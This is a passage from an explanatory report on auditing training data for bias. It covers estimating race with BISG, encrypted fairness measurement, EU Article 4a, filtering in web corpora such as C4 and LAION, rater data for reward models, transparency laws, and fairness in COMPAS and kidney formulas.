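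Multiplying the two figures is valid only if surname and address are unrelated within each race. Broad categories can break this assumption, as McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*. "Asian" covers people of Indian, Chinese and Filipino descent, who have different surnames and tend to live in different places. Even so, the probabilities are fairly accurate on average. LinkedIn compared them with its members' own answers and found that adding first names brought no meaningful improvement. Leaving out the address improved the overall fit slightly but made the estimates worse for smaller groups.

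Adding up each person's probability of belonging to a group gives an estimate of how many members of that group a dataset contains. This is a doubtful way to test representation because it assumes that the people in the dataset resemble the census population. If a lender had attracted only White customers from a half-Black postcode, the census figures would still raise each customer's probability of being Black, and the estimate would understate how underrepresented Black residents were. McCartan and colleagues advise using the racial mix of the studied population if it is known, but a developer testing representation usually doesn't know it.

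### How wrong groups distort a gap

The bank in the earlier example had two districts, and its officers approved 80% of group A and 40% of group B in both. If it hadn't recorded applicants' groups, it might know only that 90% of its northern applicants belong to group A and 90% of its southern applicants to group B. It would see approval rates of 76% in the north and 44% in the south. It could then estimate the gap between the two groups' approval rates in three ways.

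- It could assign everyone to their likeliest group, which gives 76 − 44 = 32 points.
- It could count each applicant as nine-tenths of a member of one group and one-tenth of the other. Averaging the district rates in those proportions gives about 26 points, the same gap as in the model's scores.
- It could look for the two group rates, *a* and *b*, that would produce the district figures. Solving 0.9*a* + 0.1*b* = 76 and 0.1*a* + 0.9*b* = 44 gives *a* = 80 and *b* = 40, the true gap.

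Whether solving for the rates is the best choice depends on how the lender behaves. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, imagine a rich neighbourhood with 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor one with the numbers reversed. One lender approves everybody in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. Another favours group B within each neighbourhood, approving 80% of its members in the rich one and 30% in the poor one, against 70% and 20% for group A. The table shows the results of all three methods for each lender, with gaps in percentage points.

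| Lender | True gap | Likeliest group | Weighted | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the groups differently in both districts | 40 | 32 | 26 | 40 |
| Looks only at the neighbourhood | 40 | 100 | 40 | 250 |
| Favours group B among neighbours | 10 | 46 | 18 | 115 |

A gap of 250 percentage points is impossible, so the analyst at least knows that something is wrong. Solving for the rates works only if each group's approval rate is the same in every district. Weighting works only if all groups within a district have the same approval rate, so it fails when a lender treats neighbours of different races differently, which is what an auditor is trying to detect. Assigning people to their most likely group can either overstate or understate the gap.

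Chen and colleagues tested common methods of estimating race on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which lenders had recorded race. When race was estimated from location alone, assigning each applicant to a single group overstated the gaps in approval between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting applicants by their probability of belonging to each group understated them. A cut-off of 90% probability left 63% of applicants in no group, compared with 6.5% at a cut-off of 50%. A lot of money can depend on these choices, since regulators had relied on Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) in a case that ended with a $98 million fine for a car-loan company.

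McCartan and colleagues developed a better estimator by assuming that, among people of the same race in the same place, surname is unrelated to the outcome. Differences in outcome between people with different surnames then provide information about race, much as the differences between districts did for the bank. They tested the estimator on voters in North Carolina, where the register includes race. Black voters were 54.6 percentage points more likely than White voters to be registered Democrats. The most popular BISG estimator put the gap at 24.1 points, and theirs put it at 48.5. The assumption about surnames would fail if an employer rejected applicants because of their names.

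Fisher and colleagues at the company Stratyfy estimate group rates by ordinary regression. They suggest leaving out the address where it directly affects the decision, and they match the starting racial mix to applicants' incomes. On partly simulated data built from Los Angeles mortgage applications, this reduced the typical error in the ratio of Black to White approval rates from 10.6 percentage points to 2.2. They also cite a study of small-business loans in which the estimated approval gap was 1.4 points with BISG weighting and 2.3 with race probabilities estimated from images. A developer who reports a gap from inferred groups should therefore name the estimator and explain why its assumption suits the decision.

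### Comparing groups under encryption

Any such comparison has to combine race estimates with outcomes, and people most fear a file that contains both for every named person. LinkedIn avoids creating such a file by using secure two-party computation, which lets two teams calculate a joint result without seeing each other's data. Its responsible-AI team has the race probabilities, and a product team has the results of the system being tested.

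Each team scrambles the member numbers with its own secret key and passes them to the other team to scramble again. The order of the keys doesn't matter, so each member has the same doubly scrambled number in both lists. The teams can match the rows and then delete the numbers. The product team also encrypts its results in a form that allows addition. If three members have results of 1, 0 and 1 and probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.4 of belonging to a group, the responsible-AI team can compute the weighted total of 1.1 without being able to read any of the results. The product team decrypts only the totals. Dividing 1.1 by the sum of the probabilities, 1.3, gives the group's average result of about 0.85.

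Members who stated their race have a further safeguard. Before the calculation starts, the program randomly changes about 5% of their answers, so nobody who sees an answer can be certain it is real.

LinkedIn's paper *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) set out this design, and Osoba and colleagues have since run it on live systems. The encryption barely reduces accuracy. On synthetic data with a known answer of 0.1200, the encrypted calculation gave 0.1202. Osoba and colleagues found no significant racial difference in a system that ranks members or in one that recommends items to them.

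Those two results are weaker evidence of fairness than they look. LinkedIn uses the weighted estimate, which tends to understate gaps, and Osoba and colleagues accept that members with ambiguous names and addresses pull any measured gap towards zero. LinkedIn also counts a difference only if the groups' confidence intervals don't overlap. For two equally precise estimates, that requires a gap about 1.4 times as large as an ordinary test at the same level would. The recommendation test also left out residents of some states because of local privacy laws. Every group in it scored below 80% of the average for the full test data, so the people tested evidently differed from the system's users as a whole.

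### Looking for badly served clusters

Developers can also search for people the model serves badly without knowing who they are. The hospital would train a trial model and use a program to sort its 3,000 test photographs into clusters of similar ones. Suppose the model is wrong on 10% of all the photographs, but in one cluster of 80 it is wrong on 32, when a 10% error rate would give about eight. Someone then looks at those 80 photographs and may find that they show dark soles under poor light. The method's advantage over a list of recorded traits is that nobody has to think of that combination in advance.

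The search will miss a group that is spread thinly across the clusters. If 9% of the photographs in every cluster show dark skin, and the model is wrong on 40% of those and 7% of the rest, every cluster has an error rate of about 10% and none stands out. It will also miss any labelling errors that the model has learned to repeat. Chance produces false alarms. Among 100 clusters, about five would fail a test at the 5% level even if the model were equally accurate for everyone, so the hospital should check any suspicious cluster on new photographs.

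Clusters help even less when the complaint is about unequal decisions. The bank could find a cluster of applicants with a low approval rate, but it couldn't tell whether most of them belong to one ethnic group without knowing their ethnicity.

### Is it safe to record the groups?

The main argument for recording group membership is that methods that avoid it can miss a gap between groups or misstate its size by half or more. If a company chooses not to record group membership, neither it nor its regulator can reliably tell whether it treats people fairly.

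Opponents worry about what happens to the records afterwards. Osoba and colleagues, who built a system to measure race, acknowledge several dangers. Someone may identify individuals from published totals or use data collected to check fairness to discriminate instead, and people may stop trusting a company that collects such data. These harms fall hardest on the groups that the measurement is supposed to protect, and they grow as a company collects more data and keeps it longer. Inference adds another harm, because it can assign people a race they never claimed, without their knowledge.

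Much of this danger comes from permanent records with names attached, and a bias test doesn't need a permanent file or names in its results. A random sample, totals for large groups and prompt deletion would meet many of the objections, but totals for small areas can still be used to harm people. In 1942 the US Census Bureau gave the army counts of Japanese Americans by city block, which helped the army remove them from their homes. Encryption would not have prevented this, so LinkedIn also sets minimum population sizes and requires legal approval.

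Anyone comparing groups must also decide which ones to record. The US government has a standard list of racial categories, although people of Middle Eastern descent fit it poorly. Europe has no equivalent. Osoba and colleagues note that Roma descent, African descent, religion and migration status matter to different degrees in different EU countries, and they doubt that a measurement is very useful without agreement on the groups.

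### What Article 4a allows

EU law forbids most processing of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation but not sex or age. Article 10(5) of the AI Act made an exception for detecting and correcting bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems, meaning those who develop systems for sensitive uses such as hiring or credit scoring. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that exception with a broader one, Article 4a. The table applies Article 4a's conditions to a bank that wants to test its own credit model for ethnic bias.

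| Condition | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| Strict necessity | Use ethnicity only as far as finding and correcting the bias requires |
| No adequate substitute | Establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job |
| Security and limits on re-use | Replace names with codes, use up-to-date protection, and put technical barriers in the way of other uses |
| Controlled access | Admit only authorised staff who have a duty of confidentiality, and document their access |
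| No transfer | Let no other party receive or see the data |
| Deletion | Delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first |
| Written reasons | Record why it needed the data and why other data would not do |

In practice, the rule on substitutes is stricter for some tests than for others. Invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name can show whether a model reacts to names, but not how many Roma applicants the training data contain or whether those applicants' labels are right. Guessing ethnicity from real names probably still falls under the conditions, since the guess is itself information about someone's ethnicity.

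The ban on transfer makes it difficult to use a trusted third party. A bank that sent its own ethnicity file to an outside auditor would seem to break the rule, but a statistics office that already had the data and returned only totals might not. A bank that has deleted its data may also have to collect it again to repeat the check the next year.

The second paragraph of Article 4a extends the exception to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of all other AI systems and models. They must meet the same conditions, and the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The regulation's preamble gives the example of software that scores applications for public permits. Because the exception has been moved out of Article 10, it already applies, although the EU has postponed Article 10's requirements for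 high-risk systems.

The wording was disputed until late in the process. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have allowed processing that was merely "necessary". The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor responded in January 2026 with the *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*. They supported the extension in principle, reasoning that undetected bias may put more people at risk than the processing does. But they wanted strict necessity restored and, for systems that are not high-risk, the exception limited to cases where the likely harm was "sufficiently serious". They also asked for concrete examples and warned that the word "may" left it unclear whether companies had a duty to test.

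They got most of what they asked for. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), both the Council and the Parliament insisted on strict necessity. The permit example at least partly meets the request for examples. The final text leaves out the phrase "sufficiently serious" but lists the kinds of harm that justify the processing.

It also states that the extension creates no obligation to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have that obligation under Article 10. A developer who meets every condition may collect ethnicity data to test a permit-scoring tool that isn't high-risk, but Article 4a doesn't require the test.

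## How can text and images gathered from the web be checked?

The web pages and pictures used to train large language models and image generators are harder to check for bias than a bank's loan records, because nobody has a list of the people who made them, whereas a bank has a list of its applicants. Most pages don't state who wrote them. There is also no single target population to compare them with, because people in dozens of countries use the same model to draft contracts, ask about a rash and write poems.

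Web datasets are too large for anyone to read in full. C4, a well-known collection of English web text, holds 365 million pages and is small by current standards. One person reading a page a minute without sleep would need almost 700 years to finish it. Auditors therefore read samples, count things and use software to do most of the reading. They also need to look at the pages the developers removed, because this filtering largely determines what a web collection contains.

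### From crawler to training set

Suppose a nurse in Lagos writes a blog about sexual health, partly in Nigerian Pidgin. Her pages must pass several stages of selection to reach a training set.

A blog can enter a web dataset only after a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds, has reached it. Many open collections start from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also run their own crawlers. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, notes that nobody outside those companies knows what determines which pages their crawlers collect first. Research on other crawlers suggests that the order of collection can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites, putting a new blog with few links to it at a disadvantage.

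Pages can also be filtered with blocklists of web addresses. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a list of 4.6 million blocked domains, along with a score for suspicious words in the address. Another common list, UT1, has about 3.7 million entries for adult sites and is usually used to control internet access in schools, according to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022). A school has reason to block a sexual-health blog that a language model could usefully learn from. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a list that knowingly blocks many harmless sites in order to catch more of the harmful ones.

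If the blog survives, a language identifier estimates which language it is in. C4 kept only pages that its identifier rated at least 99% likely to be English, and a page half in Pidgin would probably fail. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this step removes minority dialects and smaller languages, for which identifiers are unreliable. C4 also dropped pages with fewer than five sentences and any page containing a word from a list of "bad" words that includes "sex".

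A quality filter then removes poorly written pages, and a last step removes duplicates. For RefinedWeb, the whole process removed about 50 of every 100 pages because they weren't English, 24 for poor quality and 12 as duplicates, which left 14.

### What samples and counts can show

The simplest audit is to read a random sample. For *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a collection of Somali text, a native speaker read 20 random pages and judged all of them suitable. But if 14% of the collection were unsuitable, a sample of 20 would still contain no unsuitable pages about one time in 20. To rule out a share above 1% with the same confidence, the speaker would have to read about 300 pages and find none unsuitable, almost regardless of the collection's size.

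Software can count sources across a whole collection. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, the first thorough audit of C4, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found that Google's patent search supplied more text than any other website. Over a tenth of its patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so much of their text was probably machine-translated. The researchers also located the servers for 175,000 random web addresses, and just over half were in the United States. For every 1,000 addresses hosted there, 34 were hosted in India and fewer than one each in Pakistan and Nigeria, although each of these countries has tens of millions of English speakers. The count somewhat exaggerates the gap, because a blog written in Lagos may be hosted in Virginia.

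Another check is to count the positive and negative words near a group's name. In C4 paragraphs that mention "Jewish", 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". A question-answering model built on C4 also tended to favour Jewish people over Arab people when Dodge and colleagues asked it questions such as whether an Arab or a Jewish woman was a bad driver. The gap in positive words was smaller in New York Times articles and absent in Al Jazeera's. Dodge and colleagues accept that this doesn't prove the text caused the model's answers. Negative words near "Arab" may also describe a war rather than the people affected by it.

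All of these counts require the auditor to guess what to look for, so Dodge and colleagues also put C4 into a searchable index where anyone could look up their own website, town or religion and report what they found. They planned to keep the index online only until the end of 2021.

### What C4's word list removed

The audit's best-known result is about the pages that a list of bad words kept out of C4. The list was first used to stop a search engine from suggesting rude completions. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the collection without this filter and got 395 million pages instead of 365 million, so the list had removed about 8%. They sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics.

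To see which groups lost most, they used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would by chance:

PMI = log₂ [P(mentions group and removed) / (P(mentions group) × P(removed))]

If the list removed 32% of the pages that mention a group and 8% of all pages, the PMI would be log₂ 4, or 2. A PMI of zero would mean that the list removed pages mentioning the group at the same rate as pages overall. Words for sexual orientation had the highest PMI. In a random sample of 50 removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or not sexual.

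Dodge and colleagues also sorted pages by dialect, using a classifier trained on 60 million tweets and census data for the places they came from. The word list had removed 42% of the pages classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English.

These dialect figures depend on the classifier's accuracy. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked three native speakers to read C4 texts that the same classifier had labelled as African American Language. The speakers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability of 50–60%, but in only 23.0% of those it scored above 90%. Many of the texts were lists of search terms and rappers' names, so the 42% partly reflects pages that no speaker would recognise as the dialect. The blocklist very likely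 removed more Black writing than White writing, but the size of the gap is uncertain. An auditor who kept only the labels with the highest probabilities would have made the estimate worse.

### Whose writing a quality filter prefers

A word list is easier to inspect than a trained classifier, which is what OpenAI used to filter web pages for GPT-3, a 2020 language model. The classifier was trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on the forum Reddit from random web pages, and pages that resembled the first group counted as high quality. OpenAI didn't release the filter, so Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it from the published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers suited the study because each has a postcode, which the researchers could match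 to census figures.

The filter gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas. Each effect was small when the others were held constant. Doubling local house prices raised the average score by about one percentage point, as did a 17-point increase in the share of graduates among local adults. All the school and area traits together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject mattered more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the election scored 35 points higher than those about food.

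A high score from the filter does not appear to mean that a text is more accurate or better written. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference between its scores for reliable and unreliable news sites. The filter also rated Pulitzer Prize-winning plays and poetry below amateur fan fiction.

Different filters can have opposite effects. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on samples of Common Crawl and counted the mentions of named people that each one removed. The table shows some of their results.

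| Filter | Western men | Western women |
|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Toxicity classifier (FastText) | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering affects women most, which is true of the word list and the toxicity classifiers. But the quality filters remove far more text, and they remove more mentions of men than of women. A developer who used all the filters might end up with data in which women make up a larger share of mentions than before. The counts also cover only who is mentioned, not who wrote the pages.

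Newer filters often rely on a language model's ratings. FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection, consists of pages that a classifier scored as educational. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports that this classifier was trained on ratings from Meta's Llama 3 model. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) filtered a version of that collection further, keeping only pages above the median for factual accuracy, engagement and teaching structure, which left 16% of 322 million entries.

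Deas and colleagues tested 16 automatic filters, and 13 were more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African American Language. They also used a classifier to measure how much African American Language remained in twelve open collections. It found the dialect in 0.18% of pages in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2 and in 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu. Given what the native speakers said about the classifier, the comparison between the two collections is more trustworthy than either figure.

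Developers usually choose filters by training small models on differently filtered data and keeping the filters that raise scores on standard tests, as *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes. Deas and colleagues argue that those tests are unlikely to contain any African American Language, so the scores would not show the harm done by a filter that removes it. Developers can also consider factors other than test scores. FineWeb's developers rejected the C4 rule that scored best, which dropped lines without closing punctuation, because it removed too much text.

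### Pictures and their captions

Image generators learn from pictures paired with their captions on web pages. The German non-profit LAION published the largest open collections, as lists of web links. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane and Prabhu (2021) examined the first collection, LAION-400M, soon after its release and found pornography, depictions of rape, and racist slurs.

Two years later, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, asked whether a larger collection would be cleaner. They drew 3.2 million random captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en, which has about two billion pairs, and used a program to score each caption for hateful, targeted or aggressive speech. It flagged 0.298% of the first sample and 0.344% of the second. This difference is much larger than the 95% margins of error, which are about 0.006 and 0.003 percentage points.

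Those margins cover only random sampling error, not the program's mistakes, which matter a lot when the rate is this low. If it wrongly flagged one harmless caption in 1,000, about a third of the 0.298% would be false alarms. One caption it rated 90% likely to be hateful was a political complaint about spending on illegal immigrants, which some readers would call hateful and others wouldn't. The researchers didn't report checking the flags by hand. The collection's size may not explain the increase either, since LAION had also loosened its rule on how well a caption must match its picture. Still, the result shows that auditing a small collection can't replace auditing its successor. Projecting from the first audit's upper limit gives at most 7.1 million flagged captions in the larger collection, but the second audit's estimate was at least 7.9 million.

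LAION's safety filter checked only the images. Among the image-caption pairs it marked as safe, 0.24% of the captions scored as probably hateful, including descriptions of sexual violence beside inoffensive images.

In December 2023 LAION withdrew its collections after the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to suspected child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, the largest of them. LAION could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version with 2,236 such links removed. That is fewer than one link in two million, so a random sample of a million image-text pairs would probably have contained none. Content that is very rare and very serious needs a targeted search, such as the Stanford researchers' comparison of images with databases of known abuse material.

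In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used one such copy, from 2022, to label the apparent sex and race of nearly 200 million people in the pictures. Three AI models labelled a few million people, and the researchers used the cases where the models agreed to train a classifier for the rest. The models could share a prejudice, so two people also labelled 648 of the images. On race, agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.64 between the people and the classifier and 0.65 between the two people. The classifier therefore agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other, though people often disagree on this task.

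About 42% of the people pictured looked male and 35% female, with the rest unclear or mixed. Girrbach and colleagues then took every picture whose caption contained one of 63 crime words and calculated

relative change = (group's share of these pictures / group's share of all pictures) − 1

The figure was −0.22 for people who looked White, +0.51 for those who looked Black, and +2.06 for those who looked Middle Eastern, which means about three times their usual share. News photographs of wars and attacks may explain part of the Middle Eastern figure, but a model trained on these pairs learns the association whatever its cause.

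The labels also let the researchers compare the data with models trained on them. For more than 2,000 words, mostly occupations and social roles, they measured how often the word's pictures showed only women rather than only men, and how strongly each model associated the word with women. The first measure accounted for about 60–70% of the variation in the second. This is a correlation across words, so it doesn't mean that balancing the pictures would remove 60–70% of the bias. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't White.

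### Checking an AI auditor's work

Language models can now look for faults that nobody has listed. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) had one examine the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a collection built by applying a single recipe to over a thousand languages. The model could query 26.5 million pages and read up to 300 of them. Its instructions named no particular fault, but it had to express each one it found as a rule that a computer could run on the whole collection.

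In each of three runs, which cost under $3 apiece, the model found a farm of machine-made pages that the standard filters had missed. The farm accounted for 5.32% of the documents and 12.3% of the words. A native speaker then judged pages from each discovery, mixed with random ones, without knowing which were which. The speaker called 74% of the labelled farm pages defective, compared with 8% of the random pages. The speaker's labels supported six of the model's seven discoveries. The seventh, a supposed farm of badly translated pages, had a defect rate of 7%, no worse than the collection as a whole.

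That blind comparison makes the result credible, and any audit that relies on software could copy it. Exploring added less than one might expect. A model that only read 300 random pages also spotted the farm, and the best simple sampling method yielded more confirmed rules than any of the three runs, for less than half the cost. The rules are the lasting benefit, since they check the whole collection in under a second and can be rerun on the next crawl.

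An audit can also mislead through its choice of denominator. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among sentences flagged by at least one of four filters, C4's word list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. This shows that the filters treat flagged sentences about different groups differently, but it doesn't show which group loses more text, because sentences that no filter flagged aren't counted. Suppose the filters flag 100 of 1,000 sentences about one group, 77 of them through the word list, and 300 of 1,000 about another, 145 of them through the word list. The word list's rate is then 77% for the first group and 48% for the second, although it removes almost twice as many sentences about the second.

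Two students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The researchers had deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the share of needless deletions among everything the filters remove may be different.

### Ratings collected after the main training

A model trained on web text learns to continue text. To make it a useful assistant, developers train it further, often on people's ratings of its answers. A rater typically sees two answers and picks the better one. The developers fit a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and adjust the assistant so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

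This dataset is tiny compared with the web, and a small group of people may produce it. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, its 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. Of the 19 who answered a demographic survey, about half identified as Southeast Asian, roughly three-quarters were under 35 and none were 65 or older. The contractors' preferences, along with OpenAI's instructions, helped shape a system that other people would use.

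Averaging can also erase a minority among the raters. The usual reward model assumes that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where *r* is the reward for each answer. If 80% of raters prefer a blunt answer and 20% a gentle one, the blunt answer's reward is higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. An assistant trained hard enough to maximise reward will then be blunt nearly every time, not 80% of the time.

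Rating data is easier to check than web data because developers know who the raters are. They can count raters by country, age and first language, measure how much of the data the most active raters produced, and train a separate reward model for each large group to find where the groups' preferences differ. The PRISM project did much of the early work in 2024, when it collected ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries and recorded who gave each one. Developers now also use AI models as raters, and an audit of those ratings has to examine the written principles the models apply and compare the models' choices with people's.

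### What outsiders can learn about closed models

Most of these audits needed access to the data, and the companies behind the leading models keep their training data secret. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that disclosure had declined. C4's developers had published both filtered and unfiltered versions of the dataset, while the reports for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 didn't mention any filtering of harmful content.

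A language model's vocabulary can still provide some evidence of what text its developers collected. The model processes text as tokens, which are common words and fragments, and developers build the vocabulary from strings that occur often in a large sample of text. When OpenAI released GPT-4o, researchers noticed that many of the longest Chinese tokens in its public vocabulary were phrases from spam, pornography and gambling sites, as *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) recounts. The sample must have contained a great deal of that material, although OpenAI could have removed it before training the model.

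Outsiders can also prompt a model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage. If it does, the passage was almost certainly in its training data, but failure is only weak evidence that it wasn't, because models don't memorise most of the data they are trained on. Outsiders can rebuild a filter, as Gururangan and colleagues did, only if a description of it is available.

### What companies have to publish

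California's Training Data Transparency Act, also known as AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve categories, including the data's sources, approximate size, cleaning, and any personal or copyrighted material. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022. According to the legal research institute LawAI, it applies whether or not Californians pay for them. The law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) that the law doesn't define "high-level", and another firm, Davis+Gilbert, notes that it sets no specific penalty.

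OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published documents by the deadline. The law firm Goodwin (2026) describes OpenAI's as a short summary that touches on each category, and Anthropic's as more structured. OpenAI lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from human labellers and users. That list isn't detailed enough to show how much of the text comes from Nigeria, for example. xAI sued instead, arguing that the law exposes trade secrets and compels speech. A federal court ruled against it in March 2026, and xAI is appealing.

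The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training data, and the European Commission began enforcing the Act's rules for these models in August 2026. Under the Commission's template, which is more specific than California's law, large developers are to list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content. Such a list should cover most of the text, because Gururangan and colleagues found that 1% of the domains in OpenWebText, a copy of one of OpenAI's early collections, supplied 75% of its documents. But the list would leave out the nurse's blog and most small sites like it.

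AI companies' voluntary disclosures have not supplied the missing information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scorecard from Stanford and other universities, lists training data among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. For overall transparency, IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the drop may come from new questions and newly included companies, but OpenAI and Meta also fell from the top of the ranking in 2023 to the bottom of the six companies scored in every edition.

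Orr argues that even complete lists of contents wouldn't make companies accountable, because they show what a dataset contains but not why. Developers make many choices by trial and error, then describe them as a tidy series of steps, which hides the points where someone could have objected. C4's word list supports this argument. Its use was public from the start, but it looks much harder to defend once one learns that the list was meant for search suggestions.

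Requiring developers to give reasons for their filters wouldn't be enough either. C4's developers said their list was meant to remove offensive language, which sounded sensible. Only the 30 million deleted pages showed that much of what the list removed was about medicine, law and politics. To expose such mistakes, a disclosure law would have to give auditors access to a random sample of what each filter removed, which neither California's nor the EU's does.

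## When are accurate, representative data still the wrong data to use?

Patients let the skin clinic photograph their moles so that a doctor could treat them. Suppose an insurance company asks to buy the photographs to predict which of its customers will get skin cancer and charge them more. Its customers resemble the clinic's patients, biopsies have confirmed the labels, and there are no rulers in the pictures. The photographs would pass every test described so far, but many patients would still object to the sale.

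People who object to using accurate, representative data usually do so for one of four reasons. The information may have no proper place in the decision, or people may have given it for another purpose. Using the records may prolong an old injustice. Or the categories may be insulting, or be presented as showing something that nobody can see. Evidence can inform a judgement on each of these, but no calculation can settle it.

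### Is it fair to use this fact in this decision?

A fact can improve a prediction and still seem unfair to use. COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, asks defendants about their school grades and their friends' arrests as well as their own crimes. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) asked 576 Americans whether a court deciding who gets bail could fairly use each of ten kinds of information that COMPAS collects. The table gives the answers of 196 of them, who were experienced workers on Amazon's site for small paid tasks. The other 380, who matched the US population more closely, ranked the items similarly but disagreed more with one another.

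| Information about the defendant | Fair to use | Unfair to use |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of job and home | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Safety of the neighbourhood | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
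| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

Most of these respondents thought it unfair to use five of the ten features. None of the ten is a legally protected trait such as race or sex, so a developer who checked only for those would have kept them all.

To find out why, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues had people rate each kind of information on eight properties. Raters judged its relevance and reliability, whether it is private, whether people can choose it, and whether it makes them more likely to break bail. They also judged whether using it could trap people in a vicious cycle, whether it would hurt a legally protected group, and whether belonging to such a group could cause it. A simple model used a person's eight ratings to predict with 88% accuracy whether that person would call the information fair.

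The same model worked for most respondents, so they apparently reasoned similarly and disagreed mainly about the facts, especially about causes. This is encouraging, because research can establish whether living in a dangerous neighbourhood makes people miss court dates. But some respondents may have made up their minds first and chosen ratings to match. Politics also matters. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) cites research in which very liberal people thought it less fair to use such information for bail than very conservative people did.

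A majority can be wrong about fairness, and leaving out a useful fact makes decisions less accurate. If school grades do help predict who will return to court, a judge who ignores them will jail some people who would have come back. The survey's list of properties is probably more useful than its respondents' votes. The bank could ask the same eight questions about each column in its data, and would have to defend using any column that records something customers can't control and that has no plausible link to repaying a loan.

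### Race in the kidney formula

For two decades, American doctors used formulas for kidney function that explicitly included race. Kidneys filter a waste product called creatinine out of the blood, so doctors estimate how well they work from how much creatinine remains. The first widely used formula, published in 1999, gave Black patients a result about 21% higher than that of other patients with the same age, sex and blood test. A 2009 successor added 16%. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) traces the adjustment to a belief that Black people have more muscle on average, which would produce more creatinine. According to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, only 187 of the 1,628 patients in the original study were Black, and staff assigned race without explicit criteria, probably by looking at skin colour.

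The adjustment mattered a great deal for kidney transplants. American patients can start to build up waiting time when they begin dialysis or when their estimate falls to 20. If two patients' blood tests both gave 18, the one staff recorded as Black would get 18 × 1.21, or about 22, and would have to become sicker before starting to build up waiting time.

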